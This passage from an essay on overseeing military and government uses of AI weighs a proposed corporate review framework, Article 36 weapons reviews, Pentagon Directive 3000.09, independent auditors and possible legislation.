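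Turner says the company lawyer who sits in on every discussion would make the body's deliberations privileged and keep them out of lawsuits, but a lawyer's presence may not be enough. If it is, staff would see only the totals, and the company would have a reason to keep outside checkers away from the findings. Turner also expects the company to reveal selected findings in its own defence, but judges often refuse to let a party show the helpful part of a privileged record and hide the rest.

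Turner probably agreed to this secrecy so that Google's lawyers would accept the plan. A weaker body that management adopts may do more good than a stricter one it rejects, but Google adopted neither kind.

The customer may also refuse the framework's terms. The framework requires the company to be able to suspend a service within 72 hours, but under Trump's June memorandum a suspension would generally need the government's approval. The Pentagon is unlikely to agree to this requirement, since it rejected Anthropic's two much narrower limits. If a customer insists on "all lawful use", Turner proposes that the company ask for the legal memos that justify each intended use, and decline any use that breaks the standards. With today's Pentagon, this would mostly mean not selling for these purposes. The framework is more likely to work with a city police department, which has less power over its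 suppliers.

Even with better reporting, much still depends on managers. In the earlier invented example, a company stopped 65% of bad uses because staff reported 90% of them, reviewers objected to 80% of those, and managers accepted 90% of the objections. If Turner's rules raised the reporting rate to 98%, the company would stop about 71%. If managers then accepted only half of the objections, it would stop 39%, even with the same reporting rate and equally good reviewers.

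### Reviews by governments

Governments also conduct their own reviews of weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires any member state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its armed forces carry out legal reviews of weapons under their own rules.

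Military lawyers can see classified facts that a supplier can't, and their government can decline to buy a weapon that fails their review. But the government is reviewing weapons it wants, and the treaty doesn't require it to publish the results. No international body checks the reviews, and only a minority of member states are known to have a regular procedure. Reviews may also miss general-purpose AI, because an office assistant isn't obviously a weapon when an army buys it, and the lawyers may not be told if officers later use it to suggest targets.

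The Pentagon has an additional check for autonomous weapons. Under the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, which Trump has told the Pentagon to update, three senior officials must approve certain systems before formal development and again before soldiers receive them. Some systems are exempt, including supervised defences against sudden attacks, and the deputy secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Unlike Turner's reviewers, these officials can stop a project, but they work for the organisation that wants it.

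Nobody seems to have published a measure of how often two teams of weapons reviewers would agree, or how often they approve a weapon they should refuse. Reviewers also have to judge systems that are very hard to test. Molloy notes that a self-driving car would have to drive about 255 million miles without a fatal accident to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatal accident rate is no higher than human drivers'. An army can't test a system for recognising enemy tanks on anything like that scale, because it rarely meets enemy tanks. So even honest, independent reviewers may be approving a weapon whose error rate in battle nobody knows.

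### Auditors and legislation

An independent auditor could check the facts that an AI company's reviewers take on trust. Turner's framework calls for a neutral auditor whom the company and the customer both accept. This would stop the company from choosing a friendly auditor on its own, but the customer could reject anyone likely to ask hard questions. In Gujarat, auditors reported more truthfully when the plants lost the power to choose them and someone repeated a sample of their readings. For classified work, a government inspector general's office might be the most practical choice, since its staff can get clearances and don't depend on the contract. But it would still be part of the government, and would probably check whether a use was lawful, not whether it met the company's standards.

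The former NSA official Vinh Nguyen proposed writing limits into law. Those limits would apply whichever supplier a customer chose. Under Turner's framework, the company could retire a standard in favor of such a law if Congress passed binding rules with independent enforcement, and the chief scientist and five of the seven reviewers agreed that the rules were at least as strong as the standard.

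Legally requiring companies to have a review board would probably not be enough, since US law has required ethics boards for decades and no one has shown how well they work. The random audits in the new federal policy on dangerous pathogens are a better model. An AI law could require a minimum number of random audits of contracts that companies had classed as harmless.
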